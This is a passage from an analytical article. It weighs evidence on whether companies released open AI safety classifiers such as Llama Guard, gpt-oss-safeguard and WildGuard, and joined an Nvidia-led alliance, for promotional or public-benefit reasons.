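| Statement of motive beyond the launch text | Unknown | Unknown | An Nvidia official described a policy aim | Unknown |

The funding row is informative only for Llama Guard, the one release whose developer has clearly changed its commercial plans. With the invented figures above, a halt in new versions would raise the probability of the promotional explanation from 50 to 66 per cent. The halt should probably count for less here, because it began about a year before Meta launched Muse and competitors' safeguards had overtaken Llama Guard by then. In June 2026, Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub marked the projects for Llama 3 and Code Llama as archived, but not Purple Llama. That adds almost no evidence, since leaving a project open takes no effort.

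Muse Glimmer, Meta's first open-weight release in 16 months, came without a new version of Llama Guard. This does little to tell the two explanations apart, because a new version would have been likely under either.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard's lower scores, including on the test where its unreleased internal model did better. Publishing them counts modestly in OpenAI's favour, because a company interested only in publicity could have left the internal model out of the comparison and few readers would have noticed.

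The alliance's releases don't all have the same explanation. Nvidia's August post describes contributions from 19 organisations, up from seven in July. Several build on Nvidia's software. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox, Okta is working on secure connections for agents inside OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's models. Nvidia would want such work for commercial reasons, but a shared sandbox would also be a sensible foundation for a public project, so this evidence is about equally likely under either explanation. Visa and Capital One, whose main business is neither AI nor security software, have released tools for finding vulnerabilities. They may hope that others will improve tools they use themselves, which is a common reason for sharing code but doesn't fit either explanation very well.

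Tom's Hardware thought it curious that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the alliance launched. Their absence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that sell closed models would have stayed away whether they saw the alliance as Nvidia's marketing or believed that open models were dangerous.

WildGuard has the most unknowns. Ai2 is a non-profit and published the training data. Both facts fit the public-benefit explanation better, though they are not fully independent, because research institutes routinely publish data. But non-profits also depend on their reputation to attract donors and staff. Anyone could fill in the first row for all three safeguard models, since their weights are open and the test needs only labelled answers from several companies' models.
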